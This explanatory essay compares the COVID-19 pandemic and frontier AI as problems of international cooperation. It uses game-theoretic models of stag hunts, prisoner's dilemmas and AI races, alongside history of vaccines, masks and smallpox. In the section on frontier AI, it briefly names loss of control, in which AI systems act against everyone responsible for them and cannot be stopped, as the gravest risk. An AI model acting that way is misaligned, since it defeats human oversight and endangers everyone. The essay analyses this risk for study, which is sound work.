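# How a pandemic and advanced AI differ as problems of international cooperation

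## What does it mean to compare a pandemic and AI as cooperation problems?

Pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both raise cooperation problems, situations in which states would do better by adjusting their policies to one another but may fail to do so. The two problems differ in structure. No state wanted the COVID-19 virus, whereas many states want AI, private firms build most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Some writers nevertheless take the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning about AI. States largely failed to cooperate during the pandemic, closing borders, outbidding each other for medical supplies and quarrelling at the United Nations. These writers reason that governments which could not work together against a virus are unlikely to do so over a powerful technology.

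In 2020, scholars of international relations were already puzzled that states were failing to cooperate against COVID-19 when it seemed to be in their interest. Busby (2020), in *What International Relations Tells Us about COVID-19*, described pandemic control as "if not a harmony game, at least an assurance or stag hunt game", meaning that states ought to cooperate as long as they trust each other to do the same. The gains from stopping the disease together were large. A country that suppressed the virus at home remained exposed to every country that had not, and few if any countries could make all the medical goods they needed. The United States and the Soviet Union had even worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. Yet in late April 2020, when there had been about 3 million cases and more than 200,000 deaths, Busby found the global response "shambolic and largely uncoordinated".

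### Cooperation without a world government

No higher authority can hold states to their promises. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, by which they do not mean disorder. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argued that whether states keep their bargains depends on the structure of the payoffs, the expectation of future dealings, and the number of players.

A payoff structure is how each state ranks the possible combinations of its own choice and the others' choices. If two states can each cooperate or defect (stay out of the common effort or cheat on it), there are four combinations, and how the states rank them determines which game they are in.

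In harmony, each side does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Oye's example is a government that believes open trade benefits any country that practises it, even alone. Such a government will open its markets without asking for anything in return, so it doesn't need an agreement.

The stag hunt, or assurance game, is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters surround a stag. If they all stay in place, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal, the stag escapes, and the others get nothing. In the table below, each state's outcomes are ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with state A's listed first in each pair.

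| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A should therefore do whatever it expects B to do, and the same goes for B. The game can settle on joint cooperation or joint defection, depending on whether each trusts the other to cooperate.

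In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In the standard example, the police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep silent, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, he goes free and his partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate sentence.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates (silent) | B defects (talks) |
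|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates (silent)** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects (talks)** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A gets 4 instead of 3 by talking when B is silent, and 2 instead of 1 by talking when B talks. Both therefore talk and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a prisoner who is certain his partner will stay silent still gains by talking.

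In the remaining case, deadlock, at least one side prefers joint defection to joint cooperation, so no bargain is possible. If Washington and Moscow both preferred an arms race to arms control, diplomatic skill could not have produced a treaty.

Oye added to this list some advice he credited to the political scientist Harrison Wagner. Just as medical students learn to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats, an observer who sees conflict between states should suspect deadlock before looking for a subtle reason why they missed a common interest. By this advice, an observer of 2020 should suspect deadlock first. Busby's puzzle is hard because it is difficult to name a state that preferred a spreading virus to a contained one.

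Oye's second condition is that the parties expect to deal with each other again. When two parties play a prisoner's dilemma only once, each does better by defecting. If they expect to meet again, each has to weigh the immediate gain from defecting against the cooperation it would lose later. This works only if the payoffs stay roughly the same from round to round and the parties care about the later rounds. Annual military budgets meet these requirements fairly well, but a surprise attack does not, because it changes what the victim can do afterwards.

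Repetition helps mainly because it lets each side reciprocate, by answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. But this only works if each side can tell whether the other has cooperated or defected. Governments may disagree about what counts as a breach, or be unable to detect one. They may also lack the control at home to respond in kind. For example, arms makers may fight the cancellation of a weapon even though a rival government has just agreed to match the cancellation.

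Cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. Each additional player makes negotiation more difficult and raises the chance that someone in the group is short-sighted or too weak at home to keep a promise. It also becomes harder to punish a defector without hurting everyone else. Oye imagined a prisoner's dilemma with twenty prisoners instead of two, in which one confession can convict them all. The others can retaliate only by confessing too, which hurts the loyal prisoners along with the defector and may end cooperation altogether. A stag hunt also becomes riskier with more hunters. If a hunter believes that each of seven companions has an independent 90% chance of holding his place, he should expect only about a 48% chance that all seven will (0.9 to the seventh power).

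In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, the closing essay in the collection that Oye's essay opened, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane accepted that the three conditions explain a good deal, but added that perceptions are "always significant and often decisive". Leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face, which may differ from those an outside analyst would write into the table.

### Public goods and relative gains

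A public good is something that nobody can stop others from using, and one person's use does not leave less for anyone else. A street lamp is an everyday example, and the eradication of a disease is a global one. Public goods encourage free riding, because people who pay nothing towards a street lamp can still use its light.

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) drew attention to other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. The security of a block of flats, for example, depends on the tenant who most often leaves the street door open. With a best-shot good, the largest single effort sets the level. A lost walking party needs only one member who can read the map, and the world needs only one laboratory to discover a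 vaccine. Hirshleifer showed that the usual shortfall in public goods is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. This is because a careless tenant puts his own flat at risk too, which gives him a reason to shut the door, while any walker can leave the map-reading to someone else.

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, agreed that measures against the virus, from distancing to universal vaccination, follow the weakest-link rule. That rule alone implies that pandemic control should have been one of the easier tasks, but they drew a gloomier conclusion from laboratory experiments. In the standard design, each member of a group picks a number from 1 to 7, and the payoff depends on the player's own number and the lowest number anyone picks. If everyone picks 7, everyone earns 130 points, but a player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only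 10. Picking 1 guarantees 70. No one can gain by picking a lower number when everyone else picks 7, yet over repeated rounds the average choice fell towards values below 2 and the lowest choice quickly came close to 1.

Caparrós and Finus attribute this to players expecting others to make mistakes. A player who thinks that any of the others might slip has good reason to play safe, and more so as the scale increases. Laboratory players are not governments, and groups did better when members could exclude unreliable partners or when the experimenters improved the financial incentives. Still, the result partly explains Busby's puzzle, because cooperation in a stag hunt is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma but still not easy.

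Control also costs some countries more than others. The level that suits a country with high costs may be lower than the world needs, and other countries may then have to pay for the difference. Welsh (2022), in *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, doubts that pandemic control works like a chain, since rich countries can do a good deal to protect themselves whatever happens in poor ones.

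The last tool is the concept of relative gains, which are what a state gains compared with a rival rather than what it gains in absolute terms. Suppose two cafés on the same street could share a terrace that would bring one of them ten extra customers a day and the other thirty. The owner who would gain ten refuses because she doesn't want her competitor to gain thirty.

Concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even when the underlying payoffs stay the same. Suppose the figures in the stag hunt table are amounts, and each state subtracts half of the other's figure from its own. Joint cooperation is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 to each side, while defecting against a cooperator is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Joint defection is worth 1 and cooperating alone −0.5, which completes the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. If each state subtracts the whole of the other's figure,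 joint cooperation and joint defection are both worth zero, and there is no joint gain left to bargain over. Busby expected relative gains to matter less in public health than elsewhere, because inaction does so much harm. There is much less reason to expect this with a technology that brings wealth and military strength.

### Frontier AI and the features to compare

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, analysis and producing software, whereas a specialised program does one job, such as reading X-rays. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, mentions harms such as bias, invasions of privacy, deliberate misuse, breakdowns in infrastructure that depends on AI, and catastrophic incidents with uncontrolled systems. The gravest is loss of control,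 in which AI systems act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them and nobody can stop them. The paper describes AI safety as partly a weakest-link public good, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, and partly a best-shot one, because a single breakthrough in making systems reliable could benefit everyone. It also describes a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each state holds back on safety because it fears that its rivals are spending the money on offensive capabilities instead.

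Four features bear on whether a hazard of either kind is a hard or an easy case for cooperation:

- Whether anyone wants the hazard. This goes straight to the payoffs. If no state gains from a danger, states can differ only over who bears the cost of removing it. A strategic asset, meaning something a state believes it needs for economic or military power and would not leave to a rival, brings in relative gains and perhaps deadlock.
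- Who makes it. Governments can promise only what they can deliver, so it matters whether the hazard arises in nature, in a state's own laboratories or in private firms.
- How certain the harm is. States that doubt a danger will see little to gain from joint restraint, even where the danger is real.
- Whether states can check each other's conduct. Verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, is what reciprocity depends on. Welsh points out that the United States and the Soviet Union would rather have had no arms control than arms control without it. She also gives the example of chemical weapons, which a state can make inside an ordinary-looking pharmaceutical plant.

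### When an explanation carries over

A past failure predicts a new one only if the condition that caused it is present again. For example, a bridge's collapse under ice is not a reason to avoid building one in the tropics. So an explanation of the failure to cooperate on COVID-19 applies to AI if the condition it depends on also holds for AI.

Successes need the same caution. Smallpox is the standard proof that rivals can cooperate on health, but Caparrós and Finus doubt that the lesson extends even to COVID-19. Smallpox caused little disruption to rich economies, and several of its other attributes also made coordination easier. They compare this to applying lessons from the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to the far more complex problem of climate change. If lessons from a success with one virus can't safely be applied to another, lessons from a failure with a virus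 shouldn't be applied to AI without checking whether the two problems are similar enough.

Cases of successful cooperation can also rule out explanations for failure. Busby argued that because Cold War rivals with opposed political systems cooperated against smallpox, neither geopolitical rivalry nor opposed systems could adequately explain the failure in 2020. He attributed it mostly to President Trump's beliefs and temperament. If he was right, the failure is a guide to AI only to the extent that leaders with a similar outlook are in charge, and the nature of the two hazards matters little. His argument is weaker if smallpox was an unusually easy case, since rivalry might prevent a difficult agreement without preventing an easy one.

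Even if a cause that hindered cooperation in the pandemic is absent for AI, cooperation may still fail, because AI may bring obstacles that no pandemic had. Causes present in both cases can also differ in strength. A condition that was mild in 2020 may be severe for AI, or a severe one milder, so an explanation that applies to both can predict worse or better cooperation on AI than there was against the virus.

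## Did states share one interest against the virus?

No government wanted COVID-19 to spread among its own people, so in 2020 states largely shared an interest in getting rid of the virus. But their interests often clashed over scarce masks, tests and vaccines, over who would pay to control the disease, and over who was to blame for it.

### The virus and the cost of controlling it

Suppose two states trade and travel with each other so much that neither can stop the virus unless both try to control it. The effort costs each state 10 in lost business and health spending. Each gets a benefit of 50, but only if both make the effort.

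| Controlling the virus | B controls | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A controls** | 40, 40 | −10, 0 |
| **A does nothing** | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

Each state does best by matching the other, so this is a stag hunt. With these numbers, cooperation doesn't take much trust. If A thinks B will control with probability *p*, A can expect 50*p* − 10 from controlling, which is more than zero as long as *p* is above 20%. If controlling lowered A's payoff by 40 instead of 10, the game would still be a stag hunt, but cooperation would be much more fragile because A would have to be more than 80% sure of B.

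The example also assumes that both states value control equally. In 2020 some governments cared much less than others, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19* mentions "defiant rejection of effective countermeasures" at the extreme. A government that doesn't want the virus but puts the benefit of control at 8 will not accept a burden of 10 to get it, even if its neighbour is already controlling.

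Differences in cost can have the same effect. Suppose B is poor and control would cost it 60. B would then lose 10 from joint control, while A would gain 40. If A paid B 20, both would gain. This bargain is simple with one rich state but harder with several, because each would prefer that another pay.

Rich states may also be able to protect themselves without helping anyone else. In the early months of the pandemic, some of them treated health security as a private good and sealed their borders to keep the virus out. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences accepts that this could work if a state acted quickly and thoroughly, though at high economic cost and for an uncertain time. Suppose A can keep 30 of the 50 by closing its borders, even when B does nothing. Controlling the virus alone is now worth 20 to A, so A will do it whatever B does. But B's cooperation now adds only 20 for A,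 down from 40, so A has less reason to pay for it.

The funding of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, fits this pattern fairly well. In early February 2020 the WHO appealed for $675 million to fight the virus. One count put the total received in early March at only $1.2 million. By 20 April, according to Busby, the WHO had received $377 million, or 56% of the appeal. Welsh recounts that at the end of March the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, promised to put $5 trillion into the world economy, more than 7,000 times what the WHO had asked for.

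The WHO had little money of its own. Its annual budget was about $2.2 billion, while the Centers for Disease Control, the main US public health agency, had nearly $7 billion. About 80% of the WHO's income came from voluntary contributions, which donors could restrict to purposes they chose. Later appeals also fell short. The ACT Accelerator, a joint effort to develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines, had a projected need of $38.1 billion, but donors had pledged only $18.9 billion by late October 2021.

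### Blame and credit

Free riding doesn't explain all of the shortfall. In April 2020 President Trump suspended American contributions to the WHO, which had made up nearly 15% of the agency's resources in 2018 and 2019. He had criticised the agency for opposing travel bans, and critics accused it of being too deferential to China, which had been slow to share what it knew.

When one government escapes blame, another usually gets more of it. On 25 March 2020 ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met online and issued no joint statement. They reportedly could not agree on what to call the disease, because American officials insisted on "Wuhan virus". The dispute over blame continued after Trump left office. In 2021 President Biden told his intelligence agencies to investigate the origins of the virus and asked the WHO to do its own study, which China rejected.

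Governments also competed for credit, which could benefit other countries. China sent masks and other aid abroad, reportedly helping some 82 countries by April 2020, and later sold and donated vaccines. India, Russia and the United States then offered doses of their own because they were worried about China's influence. Some countries got vaccines they might not otherwise have had, although the American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out that the donations did not match case numbers or population size.

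### Masks

If the same two states have to divide a stock of 100 masks, every mask A takes is one fewer for B. Economists call this a zero-sum situation. Trust doesn't help here in the way it does in a stag hunt, because even two states that trust each other fully still have to decide which of them will have too few.

How the states divide the masks can also affect whether they control the virus. Suppose each state needs 40 masks to control its outbreak. With a stock of 100, A would be foolish to take 70, because B could not then control its outbreak and A would lose the benefit of 40 it gets from joint control. With a stock of 60, no division gives both states enough. Joint control is impossible until factories make more masks, and until then each state has good reason to take as many as it can.

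Spring 2020 looked more like the stock of 60. By 23 April, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports because of the pandemic, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO) information note *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Most of these measures applied to medical goods such as face masks, medicines and ventilators, though a few covered food and toilet paper. Counting the European Union as one, 46 WTO members had restrictions in place, but only 13 had formally notified the organisation of theirs. By the end of July the number of countries had risen to nearly 90, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Restrictions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

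The export restrictions did not necessarily break trade rules. The main trade agreement generally bans them but lets a member impose them temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of essential goods. In a pandemic, nearly every member can claim such a shortage at once.

By October 2020, governments had restricted exports of medical products whose trade had been worth $135 billion in 2019 and eased imports of products worth $165 billion, according to a data set described in a column on the economics site VoxEU. Both measures served to get as many supplies as possible into the home market, so the easing was not a sign of cooperation. Many countries, however, used neither measure.

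Export bans can also leave everyone with less. They hold down prices at home, which weakens the incentive to produce, and they encourage other countries to impose bans in return. A preliminary analysis of the same data suggested that the bans raised world prices of critical medical goods, especially protective equipment. A country that both imports and exports such goods could easily lose from a round of bans it joined in self-defence.

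The worst of the shortage was fairly short. By September 2020, the WTO (2020) reported that chronic shortages of protective equipment had eased as production and trade grew, though some developing countries still had trouble finding particular products. In 41 countries with early data, trade in medical goods grew by 38.7% in the first half of the year. The conflict over masks was real, but it depended on a fixed supply, and production soon increased.

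### Vaccines

Governments began to compete for vaccines before any had passed its trials. By November 2020, buyers had reserved 7.48 billion doses, according to a study in the *British Medical Journal* summarised by Inside Story. That was enough full courses for 3.76 billion people, out of a projected capacity of 5.96 billion courses by the end of 2021. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's population, had reserved slightly more than half of the doses, or roughly 1.9 billion courses for 1.1 billion people. The researchers expected that nearly a quarter of the world's people might have to wait until at least 2022 for a vaccine (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2020).

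Some buyers bought far more than the average. According to Duke University figures cited in *COVID-19 Vaccine Roll-Out in South Africa and Zimbabwe*, by mid-January 2021 Canada had bought enough to vaccinate its population five times over, the European Union 2.7 times and the United States twice. The African Union had ordered enough for 38% of its people.

COVAX, the vaccine arm of the ACT Accelerator, offered a cooperative alternative. It was meant to buy vaccines for all countries together, using rich members' money to pay for poor members' doses. By the end of 2020, 190 economies had agreed to take part. But many rich members also made their own, earlier deals with manufacturers. *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, which draws on interviews and press coverage, identifies these deals as the main obstacle to drug companies' work with COVAX. By the time COVAX had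 money to spend, others had bought much of the supply.

COVAX originally aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered 957 million, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*, less than a tenth of the 9.72 billion doses people worldwide had received by that December. COVAX's contracts reserved about a fifth of its doses for high-income countries. At the end of the year, just over 70% of people in high-income countries had completed the initial vaccine course, compared with about 4% in low-income countries.

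COVAX eventually came close to its original target. It had supplied nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies when it closed in December 2023, according to Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that helped run it. Coverage in the 92 poorer economies eligible for free doses had reached 57%, against a world average of 67%. That gap was far smaller than in 2021, but a vaccine does the most good while the disease is still spreading among people with no immunity, and by 2023 that period had largely passed. Gavi attributes the early delays partly to a lack of cash at the start and to export bans.

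Shao (2024), in *Hoarding Vaccines or Hedging Vaccine R&D Risks?*, argues that countries placed large orders as insurance rather than to hoard. Buyers could not know which candidates would work, so they ordered several in case some failed. Shao also points out that stockpiling made little sense because COVID-19 vaccines kept for only three to six months. This is a fair account of the motive, and early orders also gave manufacturers money and a reason to expand. But an order placed as insurance still pushes other buyers back in the queue. If several vaccines succeed, surplus doses in a shared pool go to other members, whereas under national contracts the buyer keeps them until it decides to part with them. Shao (2025), in *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?*, notes that no country has apologised for putting itself first or promised to act differently next time.

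### Cooperation among scientists and firms

While governments competed for doses, scientists shared genetic sequences and data across borders. The American company Pfizer worked with BioNTech of Germany, and AstraZeneca worked with the University of Oxford. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Canada exchanged information during their reviews, which helped speed up approval. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences calls the speed and range of the vaccine effort unprecedented, and much of it happened without formal coordination between states.

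Governments also learned from each other, mostly by watching. Welsh writes that they dropped measures that had failed elsewhere and copied stricter distancing rules that seemed to work, often without talking to the officials who devised them. She counts this as emulation, which falls well short of cooperation.

Countries shared information more readily than masks, probably because a laboratory that shares a genetic sequence still has it, and everyone may benefit if another laboratory uses the sequence to find a vaccine. They shared much less once the knowledge became a product. At the WTO, high-income countries defended the intellectual property of vaccine makers, most of them private firms, against poorer members that wanted easier access to it.

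### Smallpox

If scarce supplies and blame caused the trouble in 2020, one might expect cooperation to go smoothly when they matter less. Smallpox eradication is a good test of this because the vaccine already existed and both superpowers had an interest in ending the disease.

When the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958, the United States and its allies opposed it because they had already spent money on a campaign against malaria, according to Paxton's *Pox vobiscum*. A decade later, the malaria campaign had failed and the United States had come to support smallpox eradication. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Cold War rivalry at first prevented collaboration and then drove it. Both superpowers wanted to show what they could do and to stop importing cases, and the United States also hoped to repair the damage that the Vietnam War had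 done to its reputation.

In theory, eradication should have been an easy case for cooperation. The economist Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* starts from *R*₀, the number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If vaccination protects a fraction *p* of the population, each case infects only (1 − *p*)*R*₀ others. The disease dies out when this number falls below one, so a country has to vaccinate at least 1 − 1/*R*₀ of its people. For polio, where *R*₀ is about 6, that means five people in six. The disease is eradicated only when every country reaches its threshold, which makes eradication a weakest-link good.

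Barrett then shows that trust may not be enough. As other countries vaccinate, fewer infections cross the border, so the last country has less reason to eliminate the disease at home. It also considers only its own benefit, although eliminating the disease there would free the whole world from it and from the need to vaccinate. The last country may therefore fail to act even when all the others have eliminated the disease, and they then need to pay or pressure it.

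Smallpox eradication struggled for international funding even though its benefits far exceeded its costs. Barrett estimated the benefits at about 90 times the costs, and in a later paper at more than 400 times. The WHO's members approved the first budget, $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, by a margin of two votes. In the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who led the campaign, said it succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins".

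The failure to eradicate malaria explains some of the early reluctance, but contributions stayed low even after the campaign had shown that smallpox could be eradicated. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds this hard to reconcile with theory, which suggests that free riding should not have threatened either eradication or aid to the countries that needed it. The campaign survived partly because it was cheap. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, Henderson reckoned that most of the countries where smallpox was still present spent little more on eradicating it than they had spent on controlling it.

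Even in the standard example of successful cooperation, governments nearly missed out on a huge shared benefit over trivial sums of money. Some of the failure in 2020 would therefore probably have happened even if states had wanted exactly the same thing and had no conflicts over masks, vaccines and blame.

### When someone does want the pathogen

The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox, but it also made the virus into a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme. The country signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Several other states also had biological weapons programmes. Japan attacked Chinese towns with disease during the Second World War, and the United States ran a programme until President Nixon ended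 it in 1969.

Some states have wanted dangerous pathogens, but contagious diseases make poor weapons for most purposes because an army can't confine an epidemic to its enemy. The United States, which had nuclear weapons to rely on, gave up its biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. States that continued such programmes hid or denied them.

Some scientists also create dangerous pathogens on purpose, though not to hurt anyone. In 2011, one team in the Netherlands and another in the United States announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work would help the world recognise and prepare for a coming pandemic, while critics replied that an accident could start one. The American government stopped funding some research of this kind in 2014, resumed it under a new review process in 2017, and ordered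 another halt in 2025. Whether a laboratory accident caused COVID-19 is still disputed.

This research resembles AI more closely than biological weapons do. The people who do it want knowledge and protection, the danger is a side effect, and experts disagree about whether the benefits are worth it. The main difference is scale. Few laboratories do the work, it earns little money, and a government can suspend it for three years without noticeable harm to its economy or its army. A government that suspended work on frontier AI would expect far more harm to both.

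Nobody wanted the virus, while many states want advanced AI. That contrast holds for the virus itself, with a small exception for weapons and risky research, but it is much weaker for the pandemic as a whole. Every state wanted masks in 2020 and vaccines in 2021 and could keep them from others, and much of the worst behaviour was over these supplies. This competition is the part of the pandemic most similar to AI, and it gives more reason to worry than the shared interest in stopping the virus would suggest. But the mask shortage eased once factories made more, whereas making more AI does not settle a rivalry in which each side wants to be ahead.

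## What changes when the dangerous thing is also an asset?

A state can believe that AI is dangerous and still want it, because it expects AI to make the country richer and stronger. In the pandemic, governments competed for masks and vaccines, which threatened nobody, whereas the AI that states want is also the source of the danger.

### Why governments treat AI as a strategic asset

Officials describe many goods as strategic, from steel to semiconductors, sometimes only to justify a subsidy. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe proposed a stricter test in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021). By their test, an asset is strategic if it matters a great deal to a country's wealth or security, if firms and armed forces would not handle it well enough on their own, and if one country's gain comes at its rivals' expense. Bread is important but not strategic, because bakers supply it well enough without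 a head of government's attention.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an asset can meet the test. An early lead may reinforce itself, as with jet engines, where newcomers need decades and a lot of money to catch up. A technology may raise productivity across the whole economy, as railways did, so that the firms building it capture only a small part of the benefit. Or a country may depend on a few foreign suppliers who could stop selling to it, as with oil.

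AI plausibly meets all three conditions, whereas masks in 2020 met only the last, and only briefly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, which may be the start of a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. AI is also useful in most industries and in war. China and the United States might one day fight over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

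American documents openly describe the competition as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes a passage that calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026 President Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

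China's government also promised more support for AI in March 2025, and that August its State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through most of the economy by 2030. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may care more about developing the most capable models and China more about using them. American policy has also been inconsistent. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that fully believed the winner would take everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy these chips.

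### A model of a race

Suppose states A and B each choose between racing to build the most capable AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains *V* from getting ahead and the other loses *L* from falling behind. Racing also creates a chance *p* of a disaster in which each state would lose *D*, so each has an expected loss of *pD*. If both race, neither gets ahead, but the chance of disaster rises to *q*, because each cuts corners to keep up with the other.

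| AI race | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −*L* − *pD*, *V* − *pD* |
| **A races** | *V* − *pD*, −*L* − *pD* | −*qD*, −*qD* |

If B holds back, A gets *V* − *pD* by racing and 0 by holding back, so A does better by racing if *V* > *pD*. If B races, A gets −*qD* by racing too and −*L* − *pD* by holding back. A then does better by racing if *L* > (*q* − *p*)*D*, which means the loss from falling behind is greater than the extra danger from a second racer.

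The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate anything about real AI. A disaster costs 100 in every row.

| *V* and *L* | *p* | *q* | Racing alone | Being left behind | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20 | −60 | −30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −20 | −100 | −80 | Stag hunt |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1 | −10 | −90 | −100 | Harmony |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −20 | −20 | −30 | Harmony |

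When the chance of disaster is 20% with one racer and 30% with two, each state races whatever the other does, and both end up with −30 when they could have had 0. If those chances are 60% and 80%, even winning is not worth the danger, so neither state wants to race alone. But a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because −80 is better than −100. If a second racer would make disaster certain, holding back is best in every case.

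In the last row, no one gains by winning or loses by falling behind, so the incentive to race disappears. A virus fits this case, although the model leaves out the cost of controlling it.

If *V* in the first row falls to 0 while *L* stays at 40, racing alone brings −20 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Two states that fear falling behind, but see no gain in being ahead, can therefore stop if they trust each other. But if one of them values the lead at more than *pD*, it will race however much it trusts the other. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, since a state may want a lead now to avoid falling behind later.

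The same two conditions also allow a less familiar game, which game theorists call chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. If one racer creates a 20% chance of disaster and two create a 70% chance, a state that races alone still gets a payoff of 20. But if the other state is already racing, joining it yields −70, while holding back yields −60. Each state therefore wants to start first and hopes that the other will give way.

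### Three published models

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so if *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

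If the teams know each other's skill, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and chooses safety *s*. A rival can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − 0.2, and the rival's payoff is then roughly *s* − 0.2. Letting the leader win would give the rival *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity, so the rival overtakes if *es* is more than 0.2. To stay ahead, the leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below 0.2/*e*. At the highest enmity that limit is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At half that enmity, the limit is 0.4.

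In an early model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close can see how little safety it must give up to win. In the pandemic, by contrast, sharing information was one of the easier and more useful kinds of cooperation. Abraham and colleagues point out that the model does not cover the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest.

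In a model published by RAND, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build it receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives a payoff of *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration, by one country or both, reduces each country's payoff by *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

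If only one country accelerates, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but incurs the shared cost *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* exceeds the gain, the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20. With *c* at 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With *c* at 30, joint caution and joint acceleration are both stable.

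Joint acceleration is always stable here because a second racer adds no danger. Once one country has accelerated, both will incur *c* anyway, so the other may as well accelerate too. Assuming that a second racer adds no danger amounts to setting *q* equal to *p* in the earlier model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

A country should keep to the baseline only if its confidence that the other country will do the same exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. In the example, this threshold is 67% when the shared cost is 30 and 20% when it is 100. When the cost is only slightly above 20, the country has to be almost certain, so a stag hunt this close to being a prisoner's dilemma is nearly as hard to solve as one.

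Countries can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. Each round without AGI brings returns, such as income from weaker systems. In one version, if either country cheats by accelerating, both accelerate permanently. The threat of this punishment deters cheating if AGI is likely to be many rounds away and joint caution brings higher returns per round than joint acceleration. If AGI may come in the next round, the game may end before the punishment begins.

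Interim returns can also make cooperation harder if the faster developer earns more before AGI arrives. Suppose each country keeps to one pace until then, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round. With the figures above and equal interim returns, joint caution is stable once the shared cost exceeds 20. If accelerating alone earns 5 more per round than joint caution does, the shared cost has to exceed 65. Commercial competition gives some reason to think that the faster developer does earn more.

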